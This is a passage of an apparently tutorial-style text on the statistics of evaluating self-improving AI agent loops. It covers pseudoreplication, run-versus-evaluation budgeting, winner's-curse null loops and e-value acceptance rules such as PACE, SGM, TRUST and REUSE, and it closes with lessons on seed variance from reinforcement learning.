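| Agent's path through a task | Evaluating the finished agent again |
| Choice of tasks | Adding held-out tasks |
| Sampled proposals and early accidents | Rerunning the whole loop |

Rerunning the loop also averages out the grader's noise and the agent's path, because each new agent gets a fresh evaluation.

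### Pseudoreplication

A laboratory that evaluates one evolved agent a thousand times could divide the standard deviation of 2 points by the square root of 1,000 and report a standard error of 0.06 points. This would be correct for that agent's score but about 60 times too small for the loop. Using it for the loop would be pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as counting non-independent observations as if they were independent. The paper gives the example of a network simulation in which a million data packets from one run are a million observations of one experimental unit.

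Having several runs doesn't prevent the mistake if the analysis ignores which scores came from which run. With five runs and 200 evaluations of each agent, treating all 1,000 scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 points, while the correct figure is 1.8. The effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

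Here $r$ is 0.8, so the thousand scores carry about as much information as six.

Some published error bars measure only the variation between repeated trials of the finished product. In *EVIL*, Berghaus (2026) evolved short programs that predict sequences of events, such as taxi pick-ups. The main results report a standard deviation of 0.000 over ten trials for these programs, because a deterministic program gives the same answer every time. A second evolution run could still produce a different program with a different score, and Berghaus analyzes that variation separately.

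The usual remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as the mean of its evaluations, and calculate the standard error from those numbers. If every agent gets $m$ evaluations, the run means have variance $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2/m$, so dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ accounts for both terms of the model. Scores from successive generations of one run also need to be reduced to one number, because each agent inherits code from earlier ones.

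In a swap test, the right unit to repeat depends on the claim. Every repetition of Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test used the same discovered agent, AIDE₄₇, which came from a single main run. More repetitions would show more precisely whether AIDE₄₇ is a better improver than the human-engineered agent. Finding out whether the loop usually discovers better improvers would require testing agents from more main runs, since the experiment has a sample of one.

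### Splitting a budget between runs and evaluations

Runs are usually much more expensive than evaluations, so a laboratory has to decide how many of each to buy. If a run costs $c_R$ and an evaluation costs $c_E$, the total cost is

$$C = n(c_R + m c_E).$$

Solving for $n$ and substituting it into the variance model gives

$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_R^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}\right)(c_R + m c_E).$$

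Multiplying out the brackets produces two terms that depend on $m$. One is $m\sigma_R^2 c_E$, which grows as evaluations take money away from runs. The other is $\sigma_E^2 c_R/m$, which shrinks as evaluations become more precise. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives $\sigma_R^2 c_E = \sigma_E^2 c_R/m^2$, and therefore

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_R}{c_E}\times\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_R^2}}.$$

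The total budget does not appear in this formula, so a laboratory with more money should spend it on more runs and evaluate each final agent the same number of times as before.

Suppose a run costs $20,000 and an evaluation costs $1,250. These are close to the DGM's costs on SWE-bench, where 200 tasks would cost nearly $1,200. With the same standard deviations of 4 and 2 points, the best number of evaluations per run is √(16 × 0.25), or 2. The table shows what $450,000 would buy.

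| Evaluations per agent | Runs | Standard error of the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 15 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.27 |
| 104 | 3 | 2.31 |
| 344 | 1 | 4.00 |

Anything from one to eight evaluations per run works almost equally well, so the laboratory needs only a rough idea of the variances. The design in the last row does much worse, and it is the only one in the table that provides no estimate of the run variance. If evaluations were noisier, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best number of evaluations per run would rise to eight. For a deterministic program like those in *EVIL*, one evaluation is enough, and the rest of the money should go to reruns, which cost less than a dollar each in model fees.

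An analyst can estimate the run variance from a pilot experiment by subtracting the part due to evaluation noise, $\sigma_E^2/m$, from the variance of the run means. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues did a similar subtraction for their eight runs. The total standard deviation was 1.86 puzzles, and noise within runs accounted for about 0.9. Because variances add, the remaining standard deviation is √(1.86² − 0.9²), or 1.63 puzzles. With only a few pilot runs, the variance estimate is imprecise and can be negative.

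### Pairing runs that share a history

When two arms share a source of noise, comparing them in pairs can cancel some of it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested whether evolutionary search improved on the programs the language model had written. They gave both arms the same initial programs, so a lucky set helped both. With two programs per puzzle, the search arm solved 10.0, 6.5 and 11.2 more puzzles than the other arm on three sets of initial programs, an average gain of 9.2 with a standard error of 1.4.

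They also compared the arms with incomplete pairing, using a different set on one side for one of the three comparisons. With one program per puzzle, this raised the estimated gain from 9.9 to 13.5 puzzles.

If scores in each arm have variance $\sigma^2$ between runs and correlation $q$ within pairs, the mean difference over $n$ pairs has variance $2\sigma^2(1-q)/n$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore requires half as many runs for the same precision as independent arms. To create pairs, the free and frozen arms could branch from the same early checkpoint, or both improvers in a swap test could work on the same series of starting agents. The benefit fades if the arms soon diverge, because $q$ then falls towards zero. The checkpoints need to come from several independent runs, since pairs that all branch from one checkpoint repeat only the history after it.

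## How can a loop that never improves show a rising curve?

Each score is an agent's true performance plus some luck, and a search loop keeps the agents with the highest scores. The agents it keeps therefore tend to be lucky as well as good, an effect known as the winner's curse. Over a long run, this can produce a series of accepted changes and a rising development score even if every agent is equally good.

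### The null loop

Chen and colleagues calculate how much apparent progress luck produces in a null loop, where every proposal has the same true performance as the starting agent. The loop scores the starting agent and then $N$ proposals, and it accepts a proposal whenever its score is higher than the incumbent's. The noise in each score is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

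Under these rules, the loop accepts a proposal exactly when its score is the highest so far. Each of the first $i$ scores is equally likely to be the highest of them, so the latest one sets a record with probability $1/i$. The starting agent has the first score and the proposals have scores 2 to $N+1$, which gives an expected number of acceptances of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

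For 99 proposals the sum is 4.2, regardless of the noise level. Records at different positions are independent, so their variances, $\frac{1}{i}(1-\frac{1}{i})$, add up to 3.6, and the standard deviation of the number of records is 1.9.

The final incumbent has the highest of all $N+1$ scores. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loop will appear to gain $\sigma m_{N+1}$ on average. Here $m_n$ stands for the average size of the largest of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

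| Proposals scored | Expected acceptances | Expected apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.54σ |
| 25 | 2.9 | 1.98σ |
| 99 | 4.2 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.24σ |

If a benchmark has 60 tasks and the noise is 4.3 points, as estimated earlier for agents like the DGM's, 80 worthless proposals would produce an apparent gain of about 10 points. The DGM's 30-point rise on SWE-bench is too large for this kind of noise to explain.

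Chen and colleagues present the null loop as a reference point, since real loops break its assumptions in several ways. Agents scored on the same tasks share some of the error in their scores. If they all share it equally, the common error cancels out of every comparison, so the number of acceptances stays the same but the apparent gain shrinks. The gain halves if the common error makes up three quarters of the noise variance. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all the scores are equal and the loop accepts nothing. Ties between coarse scores, or a rule requiring a minimum margin, also reduce the number of acceptances. Many real proposals are worse than the incumbent, so the loop accepts fewer of them, but some of those it accepts make the agent worse.

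In the null loop, the incumbent keeps the lucky score that got it accepted. Rescoring the incumbent for every comparison, a common design choice, increases the number of acceptances. A worthless proposal then wins about half the time, so acceptances grow in proportion to the number of proposals. The apparent gain stays near 0.6σ because each winner has beaten only one other score.

### AIDE² against the null loop

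The main run of AIDE², the research-agent loop described earlier, accepted seven of 99 rewrites, which Srikanth and colleagues call evidence of a sustained trend. A null loop of the same length accepts 4.2 on average, and seven or more about 11% of the time. Srikanth and colleagues also report two further complete runs, with two and four acceptances, bringing the total to 13. If those runs were also 99 proposals long, three null loops would accept 12.6 on average. Proposals that crashed received no grade and should not count as draws, but if 20 of the 99 had crashed, the expected number for one null loop would fall only from 4.2 to 4.0.

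The timing of the acceptances is more informative. A null loop should average 4.2 acceptances, 2.9 of them in the first 25 proposals, because records become rare as the incumbent's score rises. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Five of these came after step 25, compared with an average of 1.3 for a null loop. A null loop would get five or more after that step only about 1% of the time. That probability is somewhat too favourable to AIDE², because the cut at 25 is arbitrary and was chosen when the pattern was already visible.

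The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The grade comes from private data that the agent under test never sees, but it is still a development score because the outer loop uses it to choose between agents. A null loop would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.075/2.51, or about 0.030, to produce this rise on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe rejected proposals' shortfalls of 0.004 to 0.007 as small relative to the variability between runs. This is the best clue to the actual noise, so the noise is probably well above 0.007. It could be 0.010, which would explain a third of the rise, or 0.030, which could explain all of it.

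Grading the starting agent ten more times would have given an estimate of the standard deviation of its scores to within a factor of about two, which is usually enough to tell 0.010 from 0.030.

The evidence that AIDE² produced a better agent comes from four benchmarks that the search did not use. They cover programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research codebases (FML-Bench) and weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2). The table gives scores, with one standard error, for the starting agent AIDE₀, the mid-run incumbent AIDE₄₇, the final incumbent AIDE₈₅ and the company's human-engineered agent.

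| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The gain from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is 7.4 standard errors on ALE-Bench, about 3.5 on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and 2.6 on WeatherBench 2, where each agent had only three attempts at one task. Luck in the search cannot explain these gains, because the search never used these benchmarks.

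The evidence for continued progress is weaker. AIDE₈₅ clearly beats AIDE₄₇ only on ALE-Bench, and on the other three benchmarks the two are within about one standard error of each other. The two rewrites accepted after step 47 may have helped with one kind of task, or one of them may have been a lucky draw. All the held-out scores also come from agents in the main run, so they do not show whether the gain is repeatable.

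Even a better agent can contain changes that do nothing. AIDE₈₅ includes a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution because of one lucky score. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

### Real gains from undirected edits

A loop can also make real progress with edits that are no better than random on average, because some edits help, others hurt, and selection keeps more of the helpful ones. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the DGM's public logs to estimate that the true effects of its SWE-bench edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. A typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

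The same paper simulates the runs with edits whose true effects average zero, using the DGM's selection rules and the noise and failure rates from the logs.

| Run on SWE-bench | Best score in the real run | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Frozen improver | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

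The simulations take their settings from the runs they imitate, so they show only that undirected edits are enough to produce such curves. Unlike a null loop, the simulated loops produce better agents, and a held-out test would confirm the gain. But their improvers never get better at choosing edits, so a confirmed gain does not by itself show compounding. The simulated scores also vary so much that an 11-point gap between one full run and one frozen run would not be unusual.

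### Held-out scores and null controls

Scoring a selected agent on held-out tasks removes the winner's curse because the luck that got it selected does not carry over to new tasks. This works less well if researchers also use the held-out benchmark to choose which checkpoint to report, because they are then reporting the highest of several noisy scores, and its upward bias grows with each checkpoint they compare.

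Held-out scoring also matters when comparing improvers. If two arms of a swap test score the same number of proposals with the same noise, their development scores are inflated equally and the bias cancels. But an improver whose proposals crash less often has more proposals scored, which inflates its best score more. With 99 graded proposals in one arm and 50 in the other, the first would appear better by 0.25σ even if neither found a real improvement.

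New tasks do not help if the grader has a bias that the search has learned to exploit. Suppose a language model used as a judge gives too much credit to long answers, and write $b$ for the undeserved credit an agent receives. If the held-out grader shares a fraction $\lambda$ of this bias, Chen and colleagues show that the expected held-out gain is wrong by

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[b(\text{final agent})-b(\text{starting agent})].$$

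If an agent gains 10 points of undeserved credit during the search, a grader with $\lambda=0.5$ will overrate it by 5 points. Using a judge from another model family does not guarantee a small $\lambda$. In a self-play study that Chen and colleagues cite, a judge learned to accept wrong answers that judges from other families also accepted. Estimating $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as an executable test.

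A null control measures the spurious gain instead of avoiding it. Chen and colleagues suggest running the same loop with shuffled feedback, so that scores no longer reflect which proposals are good, or with proposals that cannot help. Both versions keep the real loop's number of proposals and acceptance rule, so researchers don't need to assume that the noise is independent or normal. The control can be expensive, though, because evaluating proposals accounts for most of the cost in systems like AIDE².

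*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports an experiment that is close to a null control, since no large improvement was available. Small language models solved school mathematics problems by following written instructions, and a separate language model proposed one revision to the instructions per round. The loop scored each revision on 40 problems and kept it if the score went up, a rule called greedy acceptance. It accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run, but 72% to 100% of these brought no improvement on 120 separate problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points worse than it started. Under the null-loop formula, 13 acceptances would take hundreds of thousands of proposals, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must fail badly here.

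### Acceptance as a bet

A third remedy is a stricter acceptance rule, under which the loop keeps a change only when the evidence for it is strong. An ordinary significance test is awkward here because the experimenter must fix the number of tasks in advance. Checking the p-value after every task and stopping once it falls below 0.05 would push the false positive rate far above 5%.

E-values solve this problem by treating the test as a bet. The e-value is the current wealth of a bettor who starts with one unit and stakes part of it on the candidate each time the candidate and the incumbent get different results on the same task. In PACE, the stake is half the current wealth, so the wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 if only the candidate solves the task and halves if only the incumbent does.

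If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. The wealth then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, since a greater chance would push the expected wealth above 1 (Ville's inequality). A loop can therefore check the wealth after every task and accept the candidate when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, with at most a probability $\alpha$ of accepting a candidate that is no better. With $\alpha=0.05$, eight straight wins are enough for acceptance, because $1.5^8$ is about 26.

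ZayxShawn tested this rule by giving the model one harmful instruction, so that removing it was a large, known improvement. In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five with a 3-billion-parameter model, PACE accepted only that change. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help. But when the available gain was smaller, at 18 points, PACE achieved only 14 points of it on average.

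The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. PACE could accept an average of five in 100 worthless candidates, more than the 4.2 expected in a null loop with a greedy rule.

### Controlling errors over a whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the run as a whole. Their framework, SGM, bounds the probability that a run ever accepts a change that is not an improvement. It does this by dividing an error budget $\delta$ among successive tests, for example by giving test $k$ the level

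$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

These levels add up to no more than $\delta$, however long the run continues. With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test's level is 0.025 and the tenth's is 0.00045. A bettor would therefore need 40 units of wealth to pass the first test and 2,200 to pass the tenth.

Later improvements are therefore harder to detect. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, the candidate wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, and the test can use up to 512 comparisons. The test's power is 29% at a level of 0.05 but only 4.6% at the level of the tenth test. Part of this drop comes from an inefficient bet, but no valid test at that level could have more than 14.6% power with the same data. Their simplest test, which uses a fixed number of tasks, is stricter still. With 200 tasks and a level of 0.025, it accepts a candidate only if the measured gain is above 19 points.

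Wu and colleagues' own experiments gave mixed results. In a numerical integration problem with known answers, a loop that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one worthless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. SGM accepted none in 2,000 runs and ended with slightly better performance, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing every candidate at the 5% significance level also made no errors and needed fewer comparisons than SGM. In simulations with noisier effects, SGM made fewer false acceptances than the 5% rule but ended with less improvement, and almost all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect.

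### TRUST, step by step

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) argue that preventing every false acceptance is too strict. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that are worse than the incumbent by at least a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If a run accepts ten updates and one of them is worse by at least $\varepsilon$, the share for that run is 10%. If a run accepts no updates, its share is zero.

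TRUST starts with an error budget $q$, set to 0.30 in the main experiments, and handles each round as follows.

1. The proposer writes a candidate. Before any testing, a language model reads the candidate and the run's history and judges how promising it is.
2. TRUST uses that judgement to decide how much of the remaining budget to spend. By default, it spends an equal share in each round, which is 0.01 in a run of 30 rounds.
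3. It multiplies this amount by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, which gives the test level $\alpha_t$. With equal shares, the first candidate needs an e-value of 100. After four acceptances, a candidate needs only 20.
4. The candidate and the incumbent attempt tasks drawn at random from a fixed pool, and the e-value changes after each one.
5. TRUST accepts the candidate as soon as the e-value reaches $1/\alpha_t$. If the round's tasks run out first, it keeps the incumbent.

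The multiplication in step 3 works because one bad update is a smaller share of a longer list. After $R$ accepted updates, a bad one can add at most $1/(R+1)$ to the final share of bad updates. TRUST accepts a bad candidate with probability at most $\alpha_t$, so the expected addition is at most $\alpha_t/(R+1)$, which is the amount the round took from the budget. Over the whole run, the expected additions total at most $q$.

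The e-value itself comes from the difference between the two scores on each task, rescaled to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie. A candidate that is worse by exactly $\varepsilon$ has an average $Y$ of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. TRUST adds a correction of up to $\beta$ for tasks that earlier rounds have already used, which gives a boundary $u$, and multiplies the e-value by

$$1+\eta\,\frac{Y-u}{u},$$

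where $\eta$ is the share of wealth at stake.

The tolerance makes this guarantee weaker than it may sound. Gao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.10, so an update that lowers the score by 9 points does not count as an error. This puts the boundary at 0.45, below the value of a tie, so every tie counts in the candidate's favour. A bettor who stakes half their wealth each time would reach 100 after 86 ties, even if the candidate never beat the incumbent on any task. In a null loop, TRUST could accept many useless updates without breaking its guarantee, so the number of accepted updates is not evidence of improvement.

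The guarantee also depends on $\beta$ being large enough to cover the advantage that candidates get from reused tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating that advantage. In one comparison of settings, 23% of accepted updates were inferior when no correction was used, and none were inferior when $\beta=0.03$.

The main experiment compared TRUST with four other rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The three benchmarks and two language models made six settings, each with five runs of 30 rounds. Gao and colleagues used 300 held-out examples per benchmark to measure the final gain and to check, this time with no tolerance, whether each accepted update was really an improvement. The table averages their results over the six settings.

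| Acceptance rule | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The SGM rules avoided errors by accepting almost no updates. The version with the Hoeffding test accepted three in 30 runs, and the version with the Bernstein test accepted none. With only 200 validation examples, few improvements were large enough to pass.

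TRUST accepted far fewer false improvements than the greedy rule, but its final gain was only 1.2 points higher, or about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent. Its 2.4-point advantage over PACE is better supported, at about 2.6 standard errors, although PACE accepted an even smaller share of inferior updates. The greedy rule did well because it also accepted about half of the improving candidates, and their gains outweighed the losses from its mistakes.

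### When candidates learn from the test

An e-value for a single candidate assumes that the candidate was written without knowledge of the test tasks. A loop that reuses its benchmark breaks this assumption, because the improver sees earlier scores and can adapt to those particular tasks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by hiding the scores. In its method, REUSE, the improver learns only which of its candidates, if any, the loop accepted.

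The benchmark can then influence later candidates only through a short list of decisions. If the loop has accepted $p$ changes before round $t$ and each round offered $K$ candidates, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible lists. REUSE divides its error budget among all of them, as if it were testing every candidate that could have arisen. With a budget of 0.05 and eight candidates per round, the significance level for each test is 0.0016 in the first round and about $4\times10^{-16}$ in round 100 after three acceptances.

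The required gain grows much more slowly than these levels shrink, because it depends on the square root of their logarithm. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest reliably detectable gain on a 500-task benchmark is about 5 points in the first round and 12 points in round 100, if the candidate and incumbent differ on a tenth of the tasks. With 10,000 tasks, the round-100 figure falls to 2.7 points.

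The experiment used a problem with plenty of data, in which a language model revised a program that predicts forest types. Each acceptance rule had 30 runs of 200 rounds, and a separate set of 50,000 examples showed which accepted changes were real improvements. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the greedy rule accepted 75 changes that were not improvements, about 19% of all the changes it accepted. That share was 20.7% for the worst rule and zero for REUSE. A rule that split its error budget over every planned test also accepted no false improvements, but it gained only 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE.

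The greedy rule gained 7.04 points, so its 75 false acceptances did not noticeably harm the final program. But anyone who counted accepted changes as improvements would still count 75 too many.

### What a certified step leaves open

All these tests compare how well a candidate and the incumbent solve tasks. If every accepted change in a run passed such a test, that would be good evidence of accumulation. But passing only makes the diagonal entries of the agent-by-improver table more trustworthy, so showing that the improver got better still requires a swap test.

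An acceptance rule can also change the shape of the curve. SGM and REUSE require stronger evidence as a run continues, so gains accepted late tend to be larger than those accepted early, even if the quality of the proposals never changes. A researcher who plotted only the accepted gains could mistake this for acceleration. Both arms of a swap test must therefore use the same acceptance rule and start with the same error budget.

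The choice of rule affects how many runs that test needs, because it changes how much the runs vary. In ZayxShawn's experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the final gain between runs was 30 points with greedy acceptance and 4 with PACE, because greedy runs sometimes accepted a very harmful change. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 evaluation examples, runs varied more with the stricter rule, REUSE. The standard error over 30 runs was 0.26 points with REUSE and 0.08 with greedy acceptance, so REUSE would need about ten times as many runs to estimate the average gain equally precisely.

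## What did reinforcement learning learn about results from few runs?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, such as points in a video game. From 2017 onwards, researchers found that many of the field's published comparisons used too few runs to support their conclusions. These experiments resemble self-improvement loops in that each run is expensive and early luck can affect everything that follows.

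### One algorithm that looked like two

The best-known demonstration that averages of a few runs can mislead is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. The researchers trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its standard error, gave t = 9.09 and p = 0.0016, averaged over the course of training.

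Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and about six of those splits would show a significant difference at the 5% level whatever the scores were. The experiment therefore shows that five-run averages can mislead badly, but not how often they do. The t-value is also surprisingly large, because with normally distributed scores, even putting the five best runs in one group and the five worst in the other would typically give a t of only about 4. TRPO's runs may have fallen into two separate clusters, although a t-value averaged along a curve is hard to interpret.

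Seeds were only one source of false differences. The researchers also ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, with the same network size and five runs each, and got mean scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Anyone who used the weakest implementation as a baseline could have reported a ninefold improvement without a new algorithm. Some studies of the time also averaged only their best few runs.

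### How often the tests go wrong

In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. Because both groups came from the same algorithm, every significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, a test based on a bootstrap interval, which resamples the observed runs, gave false positives about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave them slightly more than 5% of the time.

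The two tests could also give different answers on the same data. When the tutorial compared two versions of an algorithm with five seeds each, Welch's test gave the p-value of 0.1 mentioned earlier, while the bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 795 to 2,692 points, which excludes zero. A later comparison with ten seeds per version supported the bootstrap result. But the bootstrap gives false positives in 10% of comparisons between identical programs, so its correct result here is little reason to trust it.

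A small pilot experiment can also lead a laboratory to plan too few runs, because a standard deviation estimated from five runs is often too low. In one of the tutorial's examples, the true standard deviation is 1 but the pilot gives 0.6. Detecting a difference of 0.9 with 80% power takes 17 runs per arm, but a laboratory using the pilot's figure would calculate that seven are enough. Its actual power with seven runs per arm would be just under 50%.

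*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) extended this work to six tests and several shapes of distribution. The table shows how often Welch's test detected a real difference in the paper's simulations when scores were normally distributed.

| Runs per arm | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
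| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |
| 30 | 48% | 97% | over 99% |

With five runs per arm and *d* = 1, the bootstrap test detected the difference 46% of the time, compared with 27% for Welch's test. This apparent advantage arises because the bootstrap test reports differences more often, including false ones. The guide advises against using it with fewer than 50 runs per arm, whereas the 2018 tutorial had set the minimum at 20.

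In the guide's simulations, rank-based tests gave too many false positives when one arm had a symmetric distribution and the other had a long upper tail. The two medians were equal, but the tests were sensitive to the difference in shape, so adding runs raised the false positive rate. Textbooks often recommend these tests when scores are not normally distributed, but the t-tests did better, with false positive rates of about 10% in the skewed cases. The guide recommends Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05, such as 0.01.

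Colas and colleagues also ran two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. SAC's mean was 0.93 standard deviations higher. They report that 10 to 15 runs per algorithm would detect this difference with 80% power. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where ten runs give only 55% power for a slightly larger effect, or with the standard calculation, which gives about 20 runs per algorithm.

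### Atari with 100 runs per game

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how far these problems affected published rankings. Its main case study was Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an algorithm learns each of 26 video games from two to three hours of play. Researchers scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, and they usually report the median over the games. Most published results came from three or five runs per game.

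Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms, and a variant of one of them, 100 times on every game. Including extra runs for one algorithm, the total was 18,200 training runs, which took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. They repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a laboratory with an ordinary budget might have reported.

Some published medians were far higher than the medians that many runs would give, and others were far lower. The algorithm OTR had a better published score than DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. Even with 100 runs per game, two identical experiments could produce medians that differed by 20%.

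With few runs, the median was also biased. Noise in each game's average affects which games end up in the middle of the ranking, so the expected median changes with the number of runs. For the algorithm SPR, it differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over its competitor DrQ. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the median requires 50 to 100 runs per game on this benchmark, and they recommend the interquartile mean partly because it requires fewer.

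Other rankings depended on how researchers had scored the runs. The published result for the algorithm CURL was the highest of ten evaluations during training, while the result for its baseline, DER, was the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, its result rose far above CURL's published score, so DER was probably the better algorithm.

A third algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game, with three runs per setting. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a dummy setting that did nothing and keeping the best of eight "settings" for each game. This selection could explain much of SUNRISE's published lead over DER. The dummy setting plays the same role as the worthless proposals in a null loop.

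Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed other researchers' published results on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. Most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had a 50% to 70% "probability of improvement", which is the chance that one run of the new algorithm beats one run of the old on a randomly chosen game. Figures close to 50% are worrying, but 70% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.74, a substantial effect, if scores on a game are normally distributed with equal spread.

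### Tuning, and what the experiment estimates

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in their manual *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

One example is DQN, a widely used algorithm, on a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs do very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing none of these failures, which makes the average look too high and the spread too small. Four of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from such a sample missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to reveal the real spread, and about 30 to estimate the average accurately.

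Patterson and colleagues warn that making results look tidier by leaving out extreme runs, or by choosing a summary that extreme runs don't affect, may hide the most important fact about an algorithm, which is that it sometimes fails completely. They ask researchers to decide first what to estimate. A confidence interval for the mean describes the average over many runs, and it narrows as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval covers a stated share of individual runs, such as 90%, so it stays wide if the runs really do differ. Someone who can run an algorithm only once needs to know the tolerance interval.

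Tuning can also bias a comparison, because the inventor of a new algorithm usually spends far more time choosing its settings than the baseline's. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for every algorithm, then rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds, so that the final result doesn't include the lucky runs that may have led to a setting being chosen.

They tested the effect of these choices by trying to reproduce a well-known comparison in which SAC beat an older algorithm, DDPG, on HalfCheetah. They used 30 runs instead of the original paper's five.

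| Version of the experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| SAC as the paper describes it | Lower mean and wider spread than published |
| SAC with 10,000 random steps at the start, which its code allowed but the paper did not mention | Mean close to the published one, spread still wider |
| The same, keeping only the best five of 30 seeds | Closest match to the published result |
| DDPG with better settings, neither algorithm using the random steps | DDPG competitive with SAC and probably better |

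The third row shows that a reader could not tell from the published curve whether someone had selected the seeds or five ordinary runs had been lucky. The last row matters more for the original claim, because much of SAC's advantage came from a poorly tuned baseline.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models, so the old questions about seeds apply to them too. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the smallest benchmark has 30 questions, and independent attempts at 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even so, a gain of a few points in a single evaluation on such a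 small benchmark is very weak evidence of improvement.

This is only evaluation noise, and training adds more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes using one run of each. When the researchers retrained a model with the same recipe and new seeds, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that ordinary error bars cover. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples. *SD-Search* (2026) notes that this method generally varies less between seeds than reinforcement learning does.

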